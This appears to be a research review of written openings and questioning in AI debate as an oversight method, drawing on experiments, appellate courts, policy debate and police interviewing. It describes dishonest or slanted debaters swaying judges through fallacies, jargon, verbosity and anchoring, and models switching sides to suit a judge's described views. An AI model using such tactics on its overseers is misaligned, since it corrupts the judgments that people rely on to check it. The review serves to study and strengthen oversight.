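*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) compared such rules in a model small enough to solve completely. In one example, two debaters disagree about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel that day, and the right verdict is the channel that was better on more days. Both debaters have all five reports, and the listener has none. Each debater may show reports that favor its own channel but cannot forge any, and the listener has time for only two reports in total.

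Glazer and Rubinstein score a rule by how many of the 2^5 = 32 possible sets of reports lead to the wrong verdict when both debaters play as well as they can.

| Who shows the reports | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|
| One debater shows two | 4 |
| Each debater shows one, simultaneously | 5 |
| Each debater shows one, sequentially | 3 |

Simultaneous debate does worst because neither debater can fit its report to the other's. Under the rule that gets it down to five errors, ten of the 32 sets come down to a coin toss. The best sequential rule specifies which replies count:

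| First debater shows | Second debater wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose channel A won on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. Its advocate shows Monday's report. The opponent would have to answer with Tuesday's, but that also favors A, so A wins. The listener has seen only Monday's report, but infers that Tuesday's also favors A because the opponent didn't produce it. If A won only on Monday and Wednesday, the opponent can answer either report and wins. The rule gives the wrong result when A won only on Monday and Tuesday, only on Wednesday and Thursday, or only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

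Under this rule, the same two reports can lead to opposite verdicts. If Monday favors A and Wednesday favors B, whoever speaks first wins, because neither report is a valid answer to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has such a pair of reports. So a verdict that depends on speaking order isn't always a sign of bias, since the listener can also infer from a reply what the second debater could not say.

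People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, and 69% chose Wednesday's, although both contain the same amount of information. But no judge would arrive at the full table by instinct, and Glazer and Rubinstein expect real rules of persuasion to be easy to put into words.

How much listeners learn from weak arguments also affects whether speakers make them. According to *Rules of Debate*, which combines a model with a laboratory experiment, speakers hold back under all the rules it considers if the audience can learn a lot from an argument that fails to convince. If the audience learns little from such arguments, the choice of rules can make the debate as informative or as uninformative as possible.

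### Listing the claims first

Glazer and Rubinstein mention another rule only in passing, but it comes much closer to a written opening. The first debater lists three days on which it claims its channel won, without showing any reports. The second debater wins if it can show that the other channel won on one of those days, and otherwise loses. This rule never leads to a wrong verdict, because a channel that won at least three days can give a true list, while one that won two or fewer must include a false day.

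The list commits the debater to a position and gives the opponent something to attack, as naming the digit in advance does. The listener has to read at most one report.

The same idea removes the disadvantage of simultaneous filing in this example, provided that a round of replies follows. Suppose both debaters list three days without seeing the other's list, and each may then show one report to challenge the other's list. Exactly one channel won at least three days, so only one debater can file a list with no false entry, and the listener can always tell which. This assumes that the opponent knows which entry is false and can prove it, which obfuscated arguments prevent.

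### Does it help to write second?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. When the debaters wrote one after the other, the judge significantly favored the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether this preference made the verdicts worse.

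The first and second debaters differed in more than speaking order, however. The first debater chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to clash with that model's own views. It often responded by choosing the side it disagreed with, which left the side it agreed with to the second debater. The actual judge, Haiku, did not have the personality described, and it picked the same side in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, whoever argued for it. If Haiku tended to share the other models' views, the second debater would have won most debates even without any advantage from going second.

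Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that having debaters write simultaneously rather than in turn had no significant effect on judge accuracy, but writing second could still be an advantage. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time when the honest debater writes second and 60% of the time when it writes first. If each order is equally common, average accuracy is 70%, and simultaneous debates could have the same average. The order would still matter to anyone relying on a single verdict, and training on these verdicts would partly reward models for writing second.

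### Slanted arguments about detective stories

Style can sway judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was the culprit. Language models gave six speeches in each debate. Both sides first set out facts that suited them, then argued for their suspect's guilt, then rebutted each other.

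Starting from one plain debate for each of four stories, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- *Anchoring* changed where already familiar facts appeared, to exploit people's tendency to cling to what they hear early.
- *Fallacies* added faulty reasoning, such as straw men and false dilemmas.
- *Jargon* added technical or legal language with no extra substance.
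- *Verbosity* made the speeches longer and added one more supporting reason.

They did this for the side accusing the culprit in some debates and the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, producing 64 slanted debates alongside the four plain ones.

Slanting a side's speeches shifted verdicts towards it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between the side's share of verdicts when its own speeches were slanted and its share when its opponent's were, so the full difference is about 17 points. The estimated shift was 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these four estimates was statistically significant by itself, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

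The design probably made these techniques look more powerful than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or complained about the padding. Debate depends on opponents making such objections. On the other hand, a model trained to win could discover techniques that work better than these four.

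After giving their verdicts, only 30% of judges correctly named the slanted side, and only 11% recognised the technique. Those who correctly named the slanted side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the slant may have protected them from it, but judges who had already decided against a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

Liu and colleagues also report an order effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which suggests that speaking first helps, the opposite of the result with the Haiku judge. But the order was fixed for each story, with the culprit's accuser opening in two stories and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other two. If the stories in which the culprit's accuser opened were easier, the same gap would appear without any order effect.

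### Does a polished opening settle the matter?

We can't answer this from the slanted debates, because Liu and colleagues didn't alter the opening speeches and nobody questioned the debaters. Elasky and colleagues found that verdicts rarely changed after the openings, but the judge may have ignored what followed or may already have had the information it needed. Questioning can reverse a first impression, as it did in Michael and colleagues' human debate about the Russian spy.

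Researchers could test this directly by giving some judges a polished version of one side's opening and others the plain version, then asking both groups for their view right after reading it and again after questioning. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much of the polished version's initial advantage remained.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges sometimes hold a fixed view before the debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Each judge recorded an answer and a confidence level, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, asking questions along the way, and then answered again.

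Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in the 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. In consultancies, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among mainstream judges but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptical judges.

Judges who started out wrong and confident were the hardest to correct:

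| Confidence before | Wrong judges corrected by debate | Right judges misled by debate | Right judges misled by consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40%) | 61.5% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50.0% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (over 70%) | 33.3% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote claims about ten less heated subjects, all scientific or technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They balanced each group so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew, for instance, will probably also misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them.

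The study covers 507 human judgments in five conditions, but the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one, in which people judged the same claim before and after a debate. The consultancy group started about ten points higher, at 51.3%, and ended at 48.8%. The final gap between the groups was therefore about nine points, much smaller than the difference in their gains, and with fewer than a hundred judges in each group, it could be due to chance. In another condition, judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that the debate taught them something about the subject, though this was not significantly better than guessing.

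Model judges gained less. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the others showed no reliable change, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told some models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after debates if its assigned belief was true (from 91% to 93%) and less accurate if it was false (from 13% to 8%). These shifts may reflect instruction-following more than a change of mind. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the same instructions, improving from 50% to 60% overall.

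### Recording the judge's view first

In both studies, every judge answered before the debate, so the researchers could tell which judges the debate had corrected and which had been right all along. But without a group that skipped this step, they couldn't tell whether writing down an answer makes judges more careful or more stubborn.

Recording the right answer doesn't reliably protect a judge from a persuasive consultant. In 140 consultancies in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the judge had recorded the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still gave the right answer at the end in only 49% of them.

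Judges' confidence ratings are more useful, at least after the debate. Carro and colleagues pooled two of their conditions and found that judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% left only 28% of the judgments and hardly improved accuracy. Confidence before the debate was less informative, since judges who began less sure improved by only about four points more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

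If judges record a view first, it makes sense to hide it from the debaters, because the models in the 2025 study of moral dilemmas often switched sides to suit the judge they had read about. Hiding such information may not affect accuracy much, though. When GPT-4o played judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew its assigned background and 77.3% if they didn't.

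### Swapped order and length limits

A practical advantage of simultaneous filing is that the judge can read the two openings in either order. This doesn't work with sequential openings, because the second responds to the first. Khan and colleagues recommended judging every debate in both orders, which doubles the work. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favored one position in the order, and did so more in debates than when they answered without help. But using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, so they think randomising the order is enough. However, they generated a new debate for the reversed order, so their test did not isolate the effect of reading the same text in a different order.

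Randomising the order of the openings makes the averages fair, but an individual verdict can still depend on which opening came first. Running a model judge on both orders shows whether its verdict changes, which someone relying on that verdict would want to know. A human judge can't forget the first reading, so testing the second order requires a second person.

Length limits are common but mostly untested. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn and Kenton and colleagues 150, but neither team ran debates without a limit for comparison. The best evidence that limits help is still the 2026 training experiment, in which the critic won by writing at length unless it had a length limit. The detective stories add little evidence. The confidence interval for the effect of verbosity ran from −0.8 to 22.3 points, and the longer speeches contained an extra reason, so judges may have responded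 to that instead of the length. Word limits also don't address jargon or fallacies.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, but they have not tried it. In their study, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. The gap may exist because physical evidence pointed to the culprit in these stories, or because more careful readers were more likely to cite it.

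### More than one judge

Carro and colleagues report their highest human accuracy for groups. After debates, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Most of this came from the debates themselves, since the individual judges in the same pool were already right 61.3% of the time. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right with probability

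3*p*² − 2*p*³,

which is about 67% for *p* = 0.613. Real judges who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes, so they gain less from voting.

Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after discussing it with each other. On panels of copies of one model, discussion could lower accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. A judge in the minority usually switched to the majority's answer, and across these single-model panels, minority judges who were right switched more often than those who were wrong.

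Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. These panels also mixed demographic personas, so the gain may not have come from the mix of models. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy under any method.

Independent votes are therefore safer for a panel of similar judges. Voting also makes it easy to balance the reading order, because half the panel can read one opening first and half the other.

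## What do courts and debate tournaments gain from written cases before oral exchange?

Federal appeals in the United States already work much like a debate with written openings. Each side files its argument in writing, the court limits what either side may add later, and judges who have read the filings question both sides' lawyers. Tournament debaters face similar limits, but they present their arguments mostly in speech. Nobody knows how often appeals are decided correctly, but several judges have recorded or estimated how often the questioning changed their minds.

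### One appeal, step by step

Suppose a burst pipe floods a warehouse and the insurer refuses to pay. The owner sues, loses and appeals. The owner can't call new witnesses, because appeal judges work from the record of the trial and look for errors in the trial judge's decision. The usual steps are:

1. The owner has 40 days to file an opening brief of up to 13,000 words. It must contain all the owner's arguments, with references to the law and the record. The main argument is that the policy covers burst pipes.
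2. The insurer has 30 days to file a response of the same length. It relies on a clause that excludes floods.
3. The owner has 21 days to file a reply half as long, which says that the clause means rivers and storms.
4. Three judges read the briefs. They can decide the case from the briefs alone or call the lawyers in for oral argument.
5. At oral argument, the judges can interrupt with questions at any point. One might ask the owner's lawyer whether the policy would also cover a burst water main in the street.
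6. The judges vote, and one of them usually writes an opinion giving the reasons.

Step 5 is short. Duvall (2007), in *When Is Oral Argument Important?*, puts the typical limit at 10 to 15 minutes per side.

### Lawyers may drop arguments but not add them

While writing the reply, the owner's lawyer notices that the insurer missed a legal deadline for rejecting the claim. This argument might have won the case, but the judges will normally ignore it because the opening brief left it out. Lawyers call this forfeiture, losing an argument by failing to raise it in time. A reply may answer the insurer's points but may not offer new grounds for overturning the decision, and oral argument is also too late to raise them. If the lawyer didn't mention the deadline at the trial either, the owner probably forfeited the argument before the appeal began.

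Courts have three main reasons for this rule. The insurer files only one brief, so it could not respond in writing to a ground first raised in the reply. The judges and their clerks research the case before the argument, and a late ground would force them to decide without research or start their research again. The rule also settles what the dispute is about, so the owner can't move to a new ground each time an old one fails, like Alice switching from Alaska to Hawaii.

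There are exceptions. Judges must check that they have the power to hear a case, even if neither side raises the matter. They may also consider a late argument if the law has changed since the opening brief, or if the point is purely legal and the other side has had a fair chance to answer it. In criminal cases, they can correct some obvious and serious errors that nobody objected to at trial. Before considering something new, they can ask both sides for extra briefs.

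The rule also restricts the owner more than the insurer, because appeal judges may uphold a decision for any reason the record supports, including one the trial judge never gave.

Under the appeal rules, the owner's lawyer can still abandon a weak argument at any time and rely on the others, so the rules allow the corrections that Krabbe wanted to protect. They only prevent a lawyer from replacing a failed argument with a new one, much like the rule in the Reno example.

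An honest debater can still lose under this rule by leaving its best reason out of the opening. Courts accept that risk partly because lawyers have weeks to write their briefs. An AI debater that writes its opening in one attempt and under a tight word limit would be more likely to leave out something important.

### From days of speeches to minutes of questions

Until fairly recently, English judges learned everything they knew about a case from oral argument, according to *Written and Oral Persuasion in the United States Courts* (Kravitz, 2009). They did not discuss the case among themselves afterwards. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2013) explains that the principle of "orality" required judges to do everything in public, so each judge announced a view when the lawyers had finished. English judges were nevertheless highly regarded. Their reputation doesn't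 prove that their decisions were accurate, but it is some evidence that a court can work well without written openings. Heavier caseloads eventually forced the English courts to change their methods.

The United States Supreme Court also began with long speeches. Two lawyers argued the *Amistad* case for eight days in 1841. In 1849, the Court limited each lawyer to two hours and refused to hear anyone who had not first filed a printed list of points and authorities. Lawyers could not refer to any book or case not on their list. This rule tied their oral arguments to what they had filed, although it covered their sources more clearly than their reasoning.

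Kravitz, a federal trial judge, writes that American courts probably shifted to writing for several reasons, including judges' workload, the cost of long-distance travel and the spread of printing. He doubts that anyone systematically decided what writing and speech were each good for. The history therefore shows that written briefs save time, but not that courts adopted them because they led to better decisions.

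In Kravitz's experience, writing an argument out exposes its gaps, and a reader can reread a difficult passage. But opposing briefs often fail to address each other's main points, sometimes deliberately. Judges can also misread briefs. As a lawyer, Kravitz more than once found at oral argument that the judges had misunderstood something important, which he could then correct.

Kravitz also believes that lawyers write more extreme briefs when they know no judge will question them, and that they rarely concede anything until they appear before one. If he is right, the prospect of questions improves briefs even when the questions themselves change no votes. Replies may improve opening statements in AI training in the same way. However, Kravitz is describing his own experience and does not compare briefs written with and without the prospect of questioning.

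### How often judges change their minds

For about ten months, Myron Bright and Richard Arnold, who sat on the same federal appeals court, recorded whether oral argument changed their views. Other judges have estimated how often it changed theirs.

| Judge | Court | Share of cases in which argument changed the judge's mind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Eighth Circuit | 31% | Record |
| Arnold | Eighth Circuit | 17% | Record |
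| Rovner | Seventh Circuit | 15–20% | Estimate |
| Michel | Federal Circuit | About 16% | Estimate |
| Dubina | Eleventh Circuit | 10% at most | Estimate |

Michel's figure combines two estimates. He said that the briefs gave him a firm inclination in 80% of cases and that oral argument failed to reverse it in 80% of those. By his estimates, argument therefore reversed a firm inclination in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of all cases. It may also have mattered in the other 20%, where he had no firm inclination.

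These rates are higher than the 1% to 6% of verdicts that changed after the openings in Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings. The comparison is loose because those debates had no questions and used language models as judges. The 31% also doesn't measure whether decisions improved, since it would include any case in which a skilful lawyer talked a judge out of the right answer.

### Courts choose which cases to hear

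The figures in the table come mostly from cases in which the judges had chosen to hear argument. Under the federal rules, a court must allow oral argument unless three judges all agree that it is unnecessary because the appeal is frivolous, earlier decisions have settled the question, or the briefs cover the case well enough. Judges usually find it unnecessary. Kravitz reports that in 2007 the federal appeals courts decided a little over 31,000 appeals on their merits and heard argument in about 8,700 of them, or 28%.

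Judges are more likely to hold oral argument when they expect it to help, so it would probably change their minds in a smaller share of cases if they held it in every appeal. Suppose it changes a judge's mind in 17% of argued cases and would change nothing in the cases decided without it. With 28% of appeals argued, oral argument would change a judge's mind in about 5% of all appeals (0.17 × 0.28).

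Courts differ greatly in how selectively they grant oral argument. Venter (2017), in *The Case Against Oral Argument*, contrasts the Seventh Circuit, which hears argument in almost every case where the parties ask for it, with the Eleventh, which hears it in 10% to 20% of cases. Dubina of the Eleventh Circuit gave a low estimate of how often argument makes a difference and Rovner of the Seventh gave a high one, the opposite of what we would expect if selection explained the difference. Estimates also vary within a court, as Rovner's colleague Frank Easterbrook thought argument made a difference in only 5% to 10% of cases. The individual judge seems to matter at least as much as the choice of cases, although these are rough estimates from a handful of people.

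When Duvall, a former clerk to an appeals judge, wrote about oral argument, courts were hearing it in about 30% of appeals, and judges said it changed their minds in less than 20% of those cases. He concludes from such figures that courts should hear fewer arguments and give each one more time. But to drop only the pointless arguments, judges would need to know in advance which ones would change their minds. An AI debate protocol that allowed questions only when the judge felt unsure after the opening statements would have the same problem, because a judge who was confident but wrong would not ask any.

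Martin and Freeman (2018), in *Wither Oral Argument?*, reject measuring the value of oral argument by whether it changes judges' minds. They argue that it also sharpens the court's reasoning, reveals how a ruling would affect other cases, and shows the public that the judges have engaged with the dispute. In AI debate, these benefits matter more if people rely on the judge's explanation as well as the verdict.

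### A justice who graded the lawyers

Judges' reports about their own minds may be unreliable. *Oral Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court* (Johnson, Spriggs and Wahlbeck, 2007) uses another source of evidence, the papers of Harry Blackmun, a Supreme Court justice from 1970 to 1994. Blackmun graded nearly every lawyer who argued before him. He gave one lawyer 5 out of 8 and wrote that the argument had persuaded him to reverse the lower court's decision.

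The researchers took a random sample of 539 cases. Blackmun had used three grading scales over the years, so they converted each grade *x* to

*z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*,

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the grades on that scale. They then subtracted the score of the lawyer defending the lower court's decision from that of the appellant's lawyer, who was asking the Court to overturn it. Call this difference *d*. Finally, they tested whether *d* predicted 3,421 votes by the other justices. They left out Blackmun's own votes because he might have given better grades to the side he already favored.

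They estimated the probability *p* of a vote for the appellant with a model of the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0.232*d* + other terms,

where the other terms include each justice's political leanings and the lawyers' experience. For an average justice in an ordinary case, each extra point of *d* multiplied the odds of a vote for the appellant by about 1.26. With everything at its average, *p* was 59.2%. It rose to 65.0% when *d* was one standard deviation higher. At the two extremes of *d* in the sample, *p* was 81.4% when the appellant's lawyer had done much better and 32.9% when the other lawyer had.

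Lawyers who argued better tended to get more votes, even from most justices who disagreed with their side politically. The association was weaker in cases that made the front page of the *New York Times*, perhaps because the justices already had firm views about them.

It's harder to tell whether the lawyers' performance caused the votes. A strong case is easier to argue well and also more likely to win votes. Johnson and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, since the Supreme Court mostly takes difficult cases with good arguments on both sides. As a check, they looked at cases the justices had agreed unanimously to hear, which might suggest that the appellant was right. Appellants' lawyers did not get higher grades in those cases. But a vote to hear a case is only a rough guide to who deserves to win it.

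Excluding Blackmun's votes doesn't fully solve the problem either. He may have read the same briefs as his colleagues, formed the same view of the case, and graded the lawyers accordingly. Hostile questions from the other justices could also have made a lawyer look worse. Either way, the grades would predict the votes even if the oral arguments hadn't influenced them.

### Adding the briefs

Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the grades might partly reflect the quality of the briefs, since a lawyer who speaks well may also have filed a good brief. Corley and Feldman (2023), in *Does Quality Matter?*, went back to the same sample and found briefs from both sides in 489 of the cases, covering 3,315 votes. They scored the writing with BriefCatch, a program that checks legal prose for features such as sentence length, transitions and jargon. They also counted the Supreme Court precedents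 each brief cited, as a rough measure of substance.

| What they compared between the two sides | Chance of a vote for the appellant, one standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for oral argument | 48.4% | 74.0% |
| Precedents cited in the brief | 54.8% | 68.7% |

Writing quality had no significant effect, which is mildly encouraging for written openings because it suggests that expert judges do not simply reward polished writing. The slanted speeches did sway Liu and colleagues' readers, who had no expert training.

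Blackmun's oral argument grades still predicted votes after the researchers accounted for the briefs. The grades were a stronger predictor than the number of precedents cited, but this doesn't show that oral argument matters more than the brief. Blackmun judged the substance of the whole argument, while a count of precedents reflects only a small part of what makes a brief persuasive. A side with the law in its favor also has more precedents to cite, so Corley and Feldman's controls cannot rule out that stronger cases produced better briefs, better grades and more votes.

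Even if good advocacy did win votes, it would not necessarily make rulings more accurate. Johnson and colleagues' model predicts a grade of 88.8 out of 100 for a highly experienced Solicitor General, the federal government's chief advocate before the Court, and 76.8 for a newcomer from outside Washington with no elite training. If such differences in skill decide cases, a more skilled lawyer can win with the weaker case. AI debate has the same weakness when the dishonest debater is more persuasive.

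### The side that gets more questions tends to lose

Chief Justice John Roberts counted the justices' questions in 28 Supreme Court arguments and found that the losing side had received more in 24 of them. *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2010) repeated the count for 2,952 cases from 1979 to 2007. Appellants won 62% of these cases. They won 71% when they received fewer questions than their opponents and 53% when they received more.

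The pattern is real but much weaker than Roberts's small sample suggested. Appellants were still slightly more likely to win than lose when they got more questions than the other side. Someone who always bet on the side with fewer questions would have been right about 59% of the time, less often than someone who always bet on the appellant. Each side received about 56 questions, and the loser got only five or six more than the winner on average.

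Epstein and colleagues offer several explanations:

- A lawyer gives a poor answer, so the justices ask follow-up questions, and further poor answers convince them that the case is weak.
- The justices already doubt one side after reading the briefs, and question it harder to test whether their doubts are justified.
- The justices have largely made up their minds and use questions to persuade their colleagues, by exposing weaknesses in the side they oppose.

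Questioning influences the verdict in all three. The justices learn from the answers in the first two, and argue through the lawyers in the third. Epstein and colleagues do not expect their data to settle the matter, since judges can behave in all these ways. They add in their 2013 book that some questions are plain requests for information. In a study they cite of 57 Supreme Court cases, the justices who talked least tended to ask the most questions of this kind.

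A single AI judge has no colleagues to persuade, so the third explanation would not apply to it. It could still use questions to confirm what it already believed. Venter suspects that appeal judges do this. She cites an experiment in which students playing police interrogators chose more questions that presumed guilt, used more coercive techniques, and judged more suspects guilty if they had been led to expect guilty suspects.

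Venter studied 100 arguments in the Seventh Circuit. In about 10% of them, the outcome differed from what the judges' questions had suggested. This fits her theory that judges rarely let the answers change their minds, but it would also fit if the briefs had usually pointed to the right result and the answers had confirmed it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing which side deserved to win each case.

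Venter suggests that judges could get the information they need by sending the parties written questions. Some courts already send lawyers something similar before oral argument, a "focus letter" that lists the issues troubling the judges. Martin and Freeman's organisation, the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers, discussed its proposals with eight federal appeals courts and found general support for these letters.

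An AI judge could likewise send both debaters its questions after reading their openings. This would give an honest debater time to find the passage that settles the matter, which honest debaters often failed to do in Khan and colleagues' debates. It would also give a dishonest debater time to prepare a consistent story, but the forfeiture rule would limit this advantage because the story would have to fit the reasons the debater had already filed.

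### What tournaments add

American policy debate, a popular format in schools and universities, shows how the same ideas work when most of the argument is spoken. Two teams of two debate a proposal, such as a change in government policy. In the usual high-school version:

1. Each of the four debaters gives an eight-minute constructive speech, in which new arguments are allowed.
2. After each constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes.
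3. Each debater then gives a five-minute rebuttal, in which new arguments are not allowed.

The team supporting the proposal speaks first and last. It usually writes out its first speech in full before the tournament, but the later speeches have to respond to what the other side has said. Debaters can quote an opponent's answers from cross-examination in later speeches, so an unwise concession can lose a team the round.

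Debaters may not make new arguments in rebuttals, but they may answer the other side and bring new evidence for arguments they have already made. If the opposing team introduces a point in its last constructive speech, the supporting team may answer it in its first rebuttal, since it has had no earlier chance. Judges have to decide whether a response is a new answer or a new argument, and they do not always agree.

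The ban matters most for the final speech, which nobody can answer. Under tournament rules, the judge would disregard an objection first raised there, like the one from the critic that changed sides.

Policy debate also shows how a commitment rule can backfire. Judges commonly treat an argument as conceded if the other team fails to answer it. Teams have therefore learned to make as many arguments as they can, and some speak so fast that untrained listeners can hardly follow. If AI debaters had to put every argument they might need into their openings, they would have a similar reason to include as many as possible. A word limit would help, and so would a rule that judges should not accept a claim merely because it went unanswered.

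Tournament results cannot show whether closed rebuttals lead to better decisions. The topics rarely have a known right answer, and organisers make teams argue both sides during a tournament. Win rates can show whether one side of a topic or one place in the speaking order has an advantage, but not whether judges chose correctly. Michael and colleagues asked experienced university debaters to argue about questions with known answers, but did not compare debates that allowed late arguments with debates that banned them.

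### How far the comparison with courts holds

The evidence on appeals has the same gap. Studies of oral argument measure judges' votes, but there is no independent record of the correct decisions to compare them with. The studies can show that something said after the briefs probably influences judges, but not that it makes their decisions more accurate.

Lawyers also have reasons for honesty that a debating model lacks. Professional rules forbid them to lie to a court and require them to disclose binding decisions that go against their client if the other side has not mentioned them. Courts can punish violations, and lawyers who appear often need judges to trust them in later cases. An AI debater assigned a false answer has to argue for something untrue, and its reputation will affect how it argues only if training penalizes past dishonesty.

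Appeal judges are also better equipped than most judges of AI debate. They know the law, have clerks, and can look up any page of the trial record that a brief cites. They may know less than the lawyers about the dispute, or about a specialised field such as patents or tax, but this gap in knowledge is much smaller than the one AI debate is meant to bridge.

These differences make some of the three reasons for forfeiture matter more than others in AI debate. Notice matters less because AI debaters can read and answer a new argument in seconds, if the rules give them another turn. Preparation matters if the judge does research between the openings and the questions, but in most experiments the judge only reads what the debaters have written. Fixing the issue matters more than it does in court. An appeal judge who hears a new claim can ask for another brief and check the record again, but a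 debate judge that can look up only one fact needs the debaters to stay on the same argument until the lookup can settle it.

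## Does getting a statement on record before questioning expose lies?

Unlike lawyers arguing an appeal, who work from a record both sides have read, a police interviewer may have evidence the suspect doesn't know about. Psychologists have tested whether interviewers catch more lies if they withhold this evidence until the suspect has given an account. In most of the experiments they do, but getting the account first helps little without hidden evidence.

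### The briefcase in the shop

In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), Hartwig first tested how well police officers spot lies using their own methods. Thirty criminal investigators, who averaged almost 22 years of experience, questioned students about a staged drug deal. They judged 56.7% of the students correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

In the next experiment, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. Others ran an innocent errand there that involved touching the same briefcase, so witnesses and fingerprints linked both groups to the scene. The interviewer revealed this evidence to some suspects at the start and to others at the end. A thief who hears the evidence first can build a story around it, while one who doesn't has to guess what is safe to admit.

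Observers who watched recordings of these interviews judged correctly about 61% of the time when the evidence came late and a little over 42% when it came early. The gap of nearly 20 points is this large partly because observers of the early-evidence interviews did worse than guessing.

Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, then turned late disclosure into a technique that interviewers could learn. Eighty-two police trainees read a case file and each questioned one mock suspect. Half had taken a three-hour course that taught them to:

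1. Find facts in the file that a guilty person would want to hide, such as a sighting of the suspect's car near the scene.
2. Ask for a free account of the day without mentioning those facts.
3. Ask specific questions that touch on them, such as whether the suspect owns a car and where it was that day.
4. Reveal the evidence only after the suspect has answered.

Step 3 matters because guilty suspects tend to leave incriminating details out of a free account, and an omission proves little. A direct question makes them admit or deny the detail, and a denial contradicts the evidence.

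| Interviewers | Guilty suspects judged correctly | Innocent suspects judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 85.7% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Untrained | 55.0% | 57.1% | 56.1% |

Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, while innocent suspects did so about equally often whether or not the interviewer was trained. With only 41 trained interviewers, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%.

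The trained interviewers were also more likely to judge a suspect guilty the more the suspect contradicted the evidence, whereas the untrained interviewers' verdicts were not significantly related to these contradictions. A judge in an AI debate might likewise need instructions to compare each answer with the written opening and the evidence.

These experiments differ from the proposal for AI debaters in two ways. In the shop experiment, every suspect gave a free account before the specific questions, so the comparison shows the benefit of getting an account before revealing evidence, not before asking questions. The suspects were also free to change their stories, though the interviewer would notice.

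### Do the results hold up?

A 2014 meta-analysis of eight studies of the technique found that liars and truth-tellers differed by about one standard deviation in how consistent their statements were with the evidence (*d* = 1.06, as reported by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022, in *Verbal Lie Detection*). This is a large effect for psychology, but Vrij and colleagues note that much of the research comes from a few laboratories, including those of the technique's inventors.

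Oleszkiewicz and Watson updated that analysis in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021). Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it early. Oleszkiewicz and Watson urge considerable caution about the size of some effects because they also found signs that smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The direction was the same in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength* (2024), where late disclosure led suspects to contradict both the evidence and themselves more often.

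More contradictions do not always lead to better verdicts. In one experiment, five police officers learned three ways of interviewing and questioned 150 mock suspects, who had played a computer game as either terrorists or builders. Revealing the evidence late worked no better than revealing it early. The officers recognised 54% of liars and 42% of truth-tellers when they revealed it late, and 53% and 47% when they revealed it early. They did better when they revealed it bit by bit, recognising 67% of liars and 74% of truth-tellers.

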